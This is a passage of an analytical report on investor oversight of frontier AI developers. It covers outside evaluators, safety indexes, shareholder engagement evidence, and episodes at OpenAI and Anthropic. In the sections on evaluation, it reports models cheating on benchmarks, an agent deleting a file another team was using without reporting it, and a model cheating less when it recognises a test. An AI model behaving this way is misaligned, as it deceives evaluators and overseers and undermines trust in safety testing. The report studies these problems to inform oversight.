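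The evidence investors should accept is a report published by the testers themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced good examples. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

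METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. METR (2026) also committed to publishing another review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that affected METR's opinions.

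The fund can use these documents to decide what to ask for, but not to answer its question. The four-company exercise covered AI agents working inside the developers, not models about to go on sale, and METR published the results about two months after the assessment ended. The fund would want a similar assessment of the next release, preferably published the day the model comes out. Asking for published evidence also means the fund can read it and still trade the shares.

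Companies are becoming more willing to accept outside evaluation. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get access much like an employee's and publish its risk assessments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. From January, investors will probably learn more by asking about the auditors' terms than by asking whether a company has any.

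Anthropic's list of evaluators shows why the terms matter, because it includes Accenture, a consulting firm that also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture may still do careful work, but a shareholder has good reason to ask how Anthropic manages this conflict of interest.

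### What outsiders can look up

The latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, is the easiest place to start. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which means a company's readiness to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

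The index mostly measures what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the July break-ins, so an investor who relies on these grades in December is missing the year's most important incidents. The index also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, where shareholders have the best chance of winning a vote.

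The Institute is a campaigning organisation, and this affects two of the 37 indicators. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. These two indicators are unlikely to change the ranking much, but an executive who dislikes a grade will probably mention them.

System cards, which developers publish when they release a model, give more technical detail. They describe the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. They rarely cover models that a company uses only internally, although one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. The developer also chooses the tests and judges the results itself.

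Even an honestly reported score can be misleading, because models sometimes cheat on tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked how 22 models had passed a set of hacking tasks and found cheating, such as looking up published solutions, in 37.1% of the passes. Excluding those passes reduced the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported almost perfect scores on the same benchmark without an audit for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Cheating on hacking tasks would make a model look more dangerous than it is, but investors can't assume that errors always overstate the danger.

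Most public safety data comes from developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to provide an alternative. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

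Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's results ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a shareholder who looked up only one Google model could be reassured or alarmed, depending on the model. An investor needs both the tracker and the index, because the tracker rates models without covering who at Google can stop a release, and the index covers governance but gives Google DeepMind a single grade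 for everything it makes.

Cheating rates also depend on how the tester words the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used one in none of five attempts. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, although customers can give vague instructions too.

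### Will investors just reward paperwork?

Few pension trustees can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. A company that wants their approval could publish a long framework, set up a committee and buy a certificate without making its models any safer. This is a serious objection, because some of the paperwork already exists. Makinde and Lee report that some companies have been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to show that their responsible AI frameworks are robust. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that such standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, so an investor can learn very little from a certificate about whether a frontier model might escape from a test.

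Calvello replies that investors already manage risks they can't observe directly, and that trustees don't need to be accountants or programmers to do it. They require borrowers to provide audited accounts and accept covenants that trigger a default if breached. Before putting money into a fund that trades by computer model, they examine how the model would have performed in the past, how it performs under stress and how the manager can switch it off. For cyber risk, they ask for evidence of controls and make someone liable if the controls fail.

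The comparison works well for questions about organisation. A trustee needs no technical training to see that the chief executive can overrule the safety team, that a tester could not publish freely or that a company reported an incident four months late. For technical questions, investors can hire experts. The funds behind the 2026 proposal on Alphabet's government customers together managed $1.15 trillion, so a technical team with a budget of $2 million a year would cost them less than $2 a year for every $1 million they manage.

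### Where the comparison with auditing fails

An accountant checks a company's books against detailed rules that other companies also follow. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, and add that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of risk management. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets conditions for how evaluators work, not for how safe a model must be, so two careful evaluators could both follow it and still disagree about whether a company should release a model.

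Nobody licenses AI evaluators either. A firm that audits a US public company must register with an oversight board that inspects its work, and the law restricts its financial ties to the client. AI evaluators largely set their own rules, and many depend on money from people in the industry. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

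*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's members have close ties to the industry through their funders and through staff who move between the members and the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften its findings so that the company invites it back.

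Established auditors and rating agencies share some of these weaknesses. Companies pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Investors should treat an AI evaluator's funding as a reason to read its report more critically, and prefer developers that use several evaluators with different funders.

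The most worrying difference is that a model may behave better during a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can do something similar without anyone at the company intending it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single test, and peralice calls it very tentative. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI has also said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

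If the same ratio applied to Gray Swan's tracker and Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised every scenario as a test, its true cheating rate would be about 20% instead of 4.1%, but nobody has shown that it recognised them all. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but this does not stop a model from recognising a test. Investors can at least ask a developer how often its models appear to notice that they are being tested, and whether it compares their test results with a sample of their work for real customers.

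## Has investor pressure changed companies in other fields?

Investors have hardly begun to ask frontier developers about losing control of their models, so the best evidence on whether such requests could work comes from investor campaigns on climate change, working conditions and corporate governance. Companies often agree to what investors ask, especially when complying costs them little. Researchers have found it much harder to show that the investors caused the change. The largest campaign, on climate change, lost some of its biggest supporters within a few years.

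### How often companies agree

Most engagement is private, so researchers depend on investors who share their records. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large investor that pressed 613 US companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (Barko, Cremers and Renneboog, 2021) covers a European investment firm that approached 660 companies around the world, mostly by letter or email. *ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk* (Hoepner, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2023) uses the records of a British asset manager. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) covers 224 investors who worked together on projects run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI).

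| Study | Engagements | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karakaş | 2,152, from 1999 to 2009 | The company made the changes the investor proposed | 18% |
| Hoepner and colleagues | 1,443, from 2005 to 2018 | The company acted on the concern and the investor closed the case | 33% |
| Dimson and colleagues | 1,077, in projects begun from 2007 to 2015 | In many projects, a higher score on a scorecard than before | 52.7% |
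| Barko and colleagues | 847, from 2005 to 2014 | The investor judged that the company had changed its policy enough | 60% |

The rates vary partly because the studies define success differently. Any rise on a PRI scorecard counted as success, whether the company improved slightly or changed completely. The British manager recorded four stages: it raised a concern, the company acknowledged it, the company acted, and the manager closed the case. By the end of the period, companies had not acknowledged the concern in 18% of cases.

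Results also vary by subject. The US investor succeeded in 24% of its governance cases but only 13% of its environmental and social ones, which needed more rounds of contact. Successful cases took nearly a year and a half on average.

In the same US data, investors' environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2% of the time when they worked with others and 2.8% when they worked alone. Combined with the overall success rate of 13%, these figures imply that joint efforts made up about a quarter of the requests but more than four-fifths of the successes. Some of this gap may arise because investors prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to succeed.

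Dimson and colleagues also tested whether a group needs a leader. Until 2010, all investors in a PRI project had equal responsibilities. From mid-2012, nearly every new project had lead investors who did most of the work and others who supported them. Having a leader raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after allowing for differences between the companies and the groups. PRI's staff decided which projects had leaders, so investors could not volunteer to lead only the easy ones. But most projects with leaders came later, when companies may have been more willing to agree. Dimson and colleagues think it unlikely that the success rate rose merely because investors had learned from experience.

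### What happened to the shares

Engagement doesn't seem to have cost shareholders money. In the US study, the target companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3% in the year after the first contact. The gain was 7.1% after successful engagements, and the market did not react to failures. Barko and colleagues found a smaller gap of 2.7% between successes and failures. They also found that sales grew faster after a success, but found no link between engagement and accounting profits. A pension trustee could use these results to answer the objection that engagement reduces returns.

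Hoepner and colleagues studied the risk of a large fall in the share price, which is closer to a safety failure. They measured it by value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a share exceeds only in its worst periods. At companies that at least acknowledged the investor's concern, value at risk fell by a modest 9% of a standard deviation compared with similar companies. Environmental engagements reduced the risk most, while governance engagements did not reduce it on average.

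Among the companies whose risk fell a lot, the number of environmental incidents in the news dropped by 26%. This supports the idea that fewer incidents made the shares safer. It is weaker evidence that the investor prevented the incidents, because Hoepner and colleagues chose these companies based on their fall in risk.

They also point out that engagement may do most of its good by preventing rare disasters, and that this is hard to detect in the data because the disasters don't happen. AI safety has the same problem in an extreme form. If investors helped prevent a developer from losing control of a model, the data would look the same as in an ordinary year.

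### Would the companies have changed anyway?

Suppose an investor asks 100 companies to publish a climate policy. Forty have already drafted one, and the request persuades another ten. The investor can truthfully report that half the companies did as it asked, although it changed the behaviour of only ten.

Investors can get such results without any dishonesty. Their staff have limited time, so they choose companies that seem likely to agree. A company that was going to act anyway can please a shareholder just by presenting its plan as a response. The investors who share their records with researchers may also be the ones with the best results.

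There are signs that some companies in the PRI projects would have changed without pressure from investors. The companies that investors chose already had better ESG ratings than their peers. In one project, on corporate lobbying about climate policy, every company counted as a success. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming to 2°C, which suggests that many of the companies would have changed anyway.

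The same doubt applies to the share prices. Karakaş found that companies with the capacity to change were more likely to agree. Such companies may also be better run, so their shares might have done well without any engagement. Researchers compare engaged companies with others of similar size in the same industry, but can't easily match them on management quality or undisclosed plans.

Studies can also underestimate investors' influence. *The Impact of Sustainable Investing* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that shareholders' influence emerges gradually as different types of shareholder build on each other's efforts. If one investor raises an issue and fails, and another succeeds with it three years later, a study of the first investor's files would record only the failure.

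### Evidence that comes closer to an experiment

Ideally, researchers would choose at random which companies investors press. They usually can't, but some events sort companies almost at random.

*The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) uses close votes to estimate how passing a shareholder proposal affects a company's share price. It covers 3,984 proposals on corporate governance at large US companies between 1997 and 2007. Companies where a proposal wins 80% of the vote probably differ in many ways from those where it wins 20%, but companies where it wins 50.1% and 49.9% are much alike on average, and a few votes cast differently would have reversed the result. Investors can't predict the result of such a close vote, so the share price beforehand doesn't yet reflect it. If prices then rise more where proposals pass, the result itself is the likely cause.

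Companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.3% in value on the day of the vote compared with those where it narrowly failed. Cuñat and colleagues estimate that adopting a proposal raised a company's value by 2.8%, after accounting for two complications: boards ignore many proposals that pass, and one success can lead to others.

The effect came largely from proposals to remove takeover defences. Removing them makes it easier for a buyer to replace bad managers, which an AI safety report would not do. Researchers cannot yet repeat the test on AI proposals, because those average about 8% support, far below the 50% needed to pass. Cuñat and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies carried out only 31.1% of the proposals that passed, compared with 3.2% of those that failed.

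*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) uses another near-random event, this time in the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. A fund just above the cut-off for an extra star attracts more money than an almost identical fund just below it, and uses the money to buy more shares. Heath and colleagues could therefore see what happened to companies when responsible investment funds bought more of their shares for reasons unrelated to the companies.

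Heath and colleagues tested whether socially responsible investment funds improve the conduct of the companies they hold, using 18 measures such as pollution, workplace injuries, employee satisfaction and board diversity. The funds held companies that behaved better than average, but the companies did not improve when the funds' stakes grew, even two or three years later. About 81% of the funds claimed to engage with companies to improve their conduct, and the effect of those funds was also close to zero. Heath and colleagues calculated that their method could have detected a meaningful change.

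They attribute this to savers and rating agencies rewarding funds more for picking good companies than for improving bad ones. They also cite research in which responsible funds voted for environmental and social proposals that were unlikely to pass, but against them when their votes could decide the result. An investor looking for allies on AI safety should therefore judge a fund by how it votes when the result is close rather than by its name.

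The study measures the effect of giving responsible funds more money, though, and a fund can double its stake in a company without ever contacting it. The finding is therefore strong evidence against relying on responsible funds in general, but weaker evidence against a determined campaign to press a company.

Two studies of actual pollution are more encouraging. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) examined about 8,000 companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street invest. The three managers were more likely to engage with companies that had high emissions, and emissions tended to fall where the managers' stakes had grown. The estimated fall was about 2% for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in their holdings.

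Large investors might prefer companies that are about to become cleaner. To test this, Azar and colleagues also used the yearly revision of two US share indexes, the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000. A company near the boundary can end up in either for almost random reasons. If it ends up in the Russell 2000, it is among the largest companies in that index, so funds that track the index buy more of its shares. Emissions fell after these purchases too. Still, 2% is a small effect. BlackRock alone met directors or executives of 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019, so few of them can have received much attention.

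New York City's pension funds ran a more concentrated campaign. From 2014 they pressed companies to let shareholders nominate directors more easily, then used that threat to ask for changes on climate and board diversity. *Shareholder activism* reports research estimating that the companies cut their carbon emissions by 7% and local air pollution by 19%, with no significant effect on share prices. Only about a third of the cases went to a vote. These figures estimate pollution itself rather than count companies' promises, though some selection bias may remain because the funds chose their targets.

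### What Exxon did after Engine No. 1 won

Engine No. 1's campaign at Exxon is the best-known case of a small investor defeating a giant company. In December 2020 the hedge fund argued that Exxon had wasted money on poor oil and gas projects, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and lacked independent directors with experience in the energy industry. Exxon was vulnerable to this criticism because it had lost about $22 billion that year and its shareholders had lost money over the previous decade, even counting dividends.

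In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the fund's four candidates to Exxon's 12-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported at least two of them, because the fund had made a convincing financial argument.

Exxon did change some of its plans. In late 2021 it raised its planned spending on carbon capture, hydrogen and other low-emission projects to $15 billion over six years, and in January 2022 it announced an aim of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. That aim excluded emissions from customers burning its fuel, which make up most of the total. Governments and other investors had also been pressing Exxon, and European oil companies had already set similar targets, so Engine No. 1 deserves only part of the credit.

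Exxon's oil and gas output rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a US shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Its board approved the deal unanimously, including the directors Engine No. 1 had put there. In January 2024 Exxon sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their climate proposal off the ballot. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit until a judge dismissed it that June. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned low-emission spending through 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

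Many shareholders were probably satisfied. Oil prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, Exxon made a record profit in 2022, and its shares more than doubled in the two years after the campaign began. Engine No. 1 had promised both better returns and a better climate strategy, but the two aims conflicted once oil became profitable. New directors owe their duty to the company, not to the campaign that elected them. A safety expert on the board of an AI developer could likewise have to choose between returns and safety if a risky model were selling well.

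### The rise and retreat of the climate coalitions

Climate Action 100+ started in December 2017 with 225 investors and grew to about 700. The investors divided the world's largest corporate emitters among themselves and asked each company to cut its emissions, report on climate risk and make its board responsible for it. By late 2022 about three-quarters of the companies had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, though few had changed their investment plans to match.

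Maastricht University's *How Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues Affect Companies* reports that 3% of US environmental and social shareholder proposals won a majority in 2016 and 20% did in 2021. Support for AI proposals has not grown nearly as fast.

The largest members then began to leave. Vanguard quit a related group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, in December 2022. JPMorgan's asset management arm and State Street left Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. BlackRock left the Net Zero group in January 2025, and the group suspended its activities a few days later.

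Republican politicians had accused the coalitions of breaking antitrust law, and some states had withdrawn money from managers they considered hostile to oil and gas. From 2023, Climate Action 100+ also wanted its members to press companies to carry out their plans as well as disclose them, and State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence. Some members who had been comfortable asking companies for information were much less comfortable asking them to do something expensive.

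Investors for Paris Compliance, a smaller group based in Canada, gave up for a different reason. It had tried to hold banks and large emitters to their voluntary net-zero promises, but concluded that it could not achieve its aims without broader changes in law and regulation. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes the group's view that the approach "only works at the margins".

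Frontier developers' safety frameworks are largely voluntary promises too, so this failure may be a better guide to AI safety than Engine No. 1's victory. It also fits a 2020 review by Kölbel and colleagues, who did not expect engagement to transform whole industries without help from policymakers. They still considered it the best-supported way for investors to change companies and thought it spread good business practices. Their evidence on success rates included early versions of several studies described here, so the review does not independently confirm them.

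### Do the conditions for success hold for frontier AI?

Companies agree more readily to requests that demand little of them. Barko and colleagues found that requests for a real reorganisation succeeded less often than requests for more transparency. Several useful safety requests are easy to meet, such as naming the person who can halt a release or publishing a log of incidents, but a long delay to a new model is harder to accept. Investors are therefore more likely to find out how a developer manages its risks than to persuade it to make large sacrifices to reduce them.

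Investor groups do better with a well-informed leader. In the PRI projects, they did better when the lead investor came from the same country as the company, especially in countries where outsiders find it hard to get information about companies. Most frontier developers are American, as are many of the world's largest investors, so suitable leaders exist. But US law makes it riskier for investors to act together than British or EU law does, and some of the most active investors on AI so far have been Canadian or Norwegian. For AI safety, having technical staff would probably help a lead investor more than being from the same country, which doesn't help a fund understand how a model behaves in a test.

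Asset managers may have a financial reason to lead engagements. Dimson and colleagues found that investors attracted more money from clients after successful engagements, and that those with experience of leading engagements attracted even more. This incentive would apply to AI safety only if clients cared about it enough to move their money.

Large investors willing to back a campaign are harder to find than they were in 2021. Engine No. 1 needed the votes of the three biggest index fund managers, and Raimonde reports that all three have since pulled back from supporting climate measures. Even famous investors need these managers' votes. *Shareholder activism* reports that the billionaire investor Carl Icahn won only 1.8% support when he campaigned at McDonald's in 2022 for better treatment of pigs.

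AI companies are also unusually hard for investors to influence. Barko and colleagues found that engagement was less likely to succeed at companies with a large controlling shareholder, rapid short-term growth or a lot of cash. Anthropic has all three, and Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also have controlling founders. Microsoft and Amazon don't have controlling founders, but both have a lot of cash.

The evidence on reputation and past experience is more favourable to investor engagement with some AI companies. Karakaş found that companies with reputations to protect were more likely to make environmental and social changes, and Barko and colleagues found that companies that had agreed to one request were more likely to agree to another. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, and Microsoft has already commissioned one outside review at investors' request. SpaceX has much less of a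 record of this kind.

The financial argument is weaker than it was at Exxon, where the losses were obvious. The US investor that Karakaş studied also tended to approach large, mature companies that were performing poorly. Shareholders in AI developers have mostly done well, and those who bought Anthropic at the offer price made a quick profit. A costly accident could change their minds, but by then the harm would have happened.

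Engagement may also be too slow. The US investor's successful engagements took nearly 18 months on average, and a typical PRI engagement lasted about two years. Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents concerned the next 6 to 12 months. An engagement that began that month and took the average time to succeed would produce a result in early 2028.

These conditions suggest that some campaigns would be much more likely to succeed than others. If a coalition led by a large US fund asked Microsoft to publish outside test reports, it would resemble the joint engagements that succeeded about half the time. If a single fund asked SpaceX to delay its next Grok model, it would have to persuade Elon Musk, and it would more closely resemble the investor that succeeded 2.8% of the time on its own.

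## Do investors push AI companies towards safety or towards speed?

Most investors who press companies about AI want faster growth. The clearest examples come from companies that use AI rather than those that build the most capable models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors have intervened mainly to protect the value of their stakes. That isn't quite the same as asking for speed, but it has seldom helped the people arguing for caution.

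### What activist funds want

Edelman Smithfield, which advises companies on communicating with investors, surveyed more than 300 institutional investors about companies' AI strategies. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues report in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* that the investors' top AI-related reason to invest in a company was faster AI-related growth than its competitors. The investors most wanted managers to explain clear plans for using AI. Dixon and colleagues don't say whether investors could choose safety as an answer, and their firm has a commercial reason to stress what activists demand. Still, the result fits what activist funds did in early 2026.

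Activist funds buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes that they expect to raise the share price. In February, Starboard Value told the travel site TripAdvisor that its pace of change on AI was "unacceptable". Elliott Management urged London Stock Exchange Group to explain better how AI would help it grow. In March, Irenic Capital told Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". A month later, Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI.

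Snap may have already planned the cuts, just as companies may have already planned the changes that safety campaigns ask for. But Irenic asked for something that would save money almost immediately, and few requests about responsible AI have had such a quick result.

None of the three companies is a frontier developer. The pressure on them still affects frontier developers indirectly, because companies rushing to adopt AI buy more of it and favour the supplier with the most capable model.

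### How investors helped bring back Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, investors had little formal power to object. Most of the venture capital firms had bought in that April, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $29 billion and gave them a share of profits but no control, according to *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). Some considered suing the board. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no board seat.

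But the investors did have money and jobs to offer. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the April figure. It had not yet sent the money, and the deal was in doubt unless Altman returned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and then offered jobs to the rest of the staff. Employees therefore risked losing a large payout by staying under the old board, and they could move to Microsoft instead. Nearly all of the more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave.

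Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft would accept Altman's return to OpenAI on the condition that the board resign and OpenAI change its governance so that nothing similar could happen again.

More details emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI. But he had opposed two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and had suggested a third, whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella said OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president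 had projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment, which helps explain Microsoft's interest.

It is less clear that investors overrode a concern about safety. ProMarket (2024) attributes Altman's dismissal to safety concerns and sees its failure as a sign of how strong the profit motive is, but the independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, testified about a report he had written for other directors before the vote. In it he accused Altman of lying and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". He later voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

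Safety was therefore at least part of the case against Altman. There is no sign that investors asked for faster development, but by trying to protect their investment, they helped remove most of the directors who had tried to hold Altman to account. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued in The Economist that AI companies need outside oversight because self-governance cannot withstand the profit motive, according to Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman's Leadership* (2024).

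### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors faced a similar test in early 2026, during the company's dispute with the US military over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract at stake was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the Defense Department also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away the business customers who provided about 80% of its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in the previous month.

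Investors told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted it to settle its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Some asked their contacts in the Trump administration to help ease tensions. Others were frustrated that Dario Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". The investors concentrated on avoiding the label. Some thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted.

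Few of them defended Anthropic in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with the defence secretary. The investors' silence is hard to interpret because one of them said Anthropic had asked for it. However, an industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern about the label.

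Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but pointed out that adversaries of the United States were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the company, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if the dispute ended up hurting it. These six are a small sample of the company's roughly 270 investors, and the largest investors have much more influence.

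Anthropic kept its limits and fought the label in court. In October it asked a full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The company's value still rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), probably mostly because revenue was growing fast. Investors seem willing to tolerate some restraint at a company growing this quickly, but limiting how one customer uses a model costs much less than delaying the model for a long time.

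### How investors received Anthropic's warnings

Despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 at which it had marketed them. That price valued the company at about $1.49 trillion. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) but down about 13% from the opening price.

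A rise of 17% is normal for an IPO. Banks tend to set the price low enough for the shares to go up, and the average first-day gain in the United States since 1980 is a little under 20%, according to Jay Ritter's figures. The rise was more impressive because the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI.

We can't infer much about how buyers saw the risk of catastrophe from the first-day gain, or from the company's value falling half a trillion dollars short of the $2 trillion investors had expected in the summer. The warnings may have contributed to the shortfall, but AI shares in general had also fallen since the summer, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms, was down 13% from its October peak.

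There are at least three ways to explain why the warnings did not put buyers off:

- **They did not believe them.** Buyers may have taken the warnings for legal caution or marketing.
- **They could not price them.** Buyers may have taken the danger seriously but had no way to estimate it.
- **They valued Anthropic's caution.** Buyers may have expected a careful company to have fewer accidents and win more customers. One early investor told Mathews that language models would never succeed if people couldn't trust them.

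Buyers may have had different reasons for buying, and index funds buy regardless of what the prospectus says. Later events could help show which explanation fits best, and the table lists what each one predicts.

| Event or test | If buyers disbelieve the warnings | If buyers cannot price them | If buyers value caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong new evidence that developers could lose control of their models | Shares fall as buyers change their minds | Little change | Anthropic's shares fall less than its rivals' |
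| Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons | Shares fall by about the value of the lost sales | Much the same fall | A smaller fall, or a rise |
| Anthropic weakens a safety commitment | No change, or a rise | No change, or a rise | Shares fall |
| Anonymous survey of buyers | Most put the chance of catastrophe near zero | Answers vary wildly, or buyers decline to guess | Many see a real risk, but a smaller one at Anthropic |

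Answering this question from share prices alone would take a long time, because an event study needs many such events and Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks. OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027, would give researchers another company to compare. A survey would be quicker and fairly cheap.

How to approach investors depends partly on how they see the risks of AI. Those who don't believe the warnings need evidence of incidents, and those who can't price the risk need better estimates of its probability and cost. Investors who already value caution mainly need a reliable way to tell which developers are careful.

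### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In September, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune. He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). If Altman meant this, he expected public shareholders to make it harder for OpenAI to be cautious.

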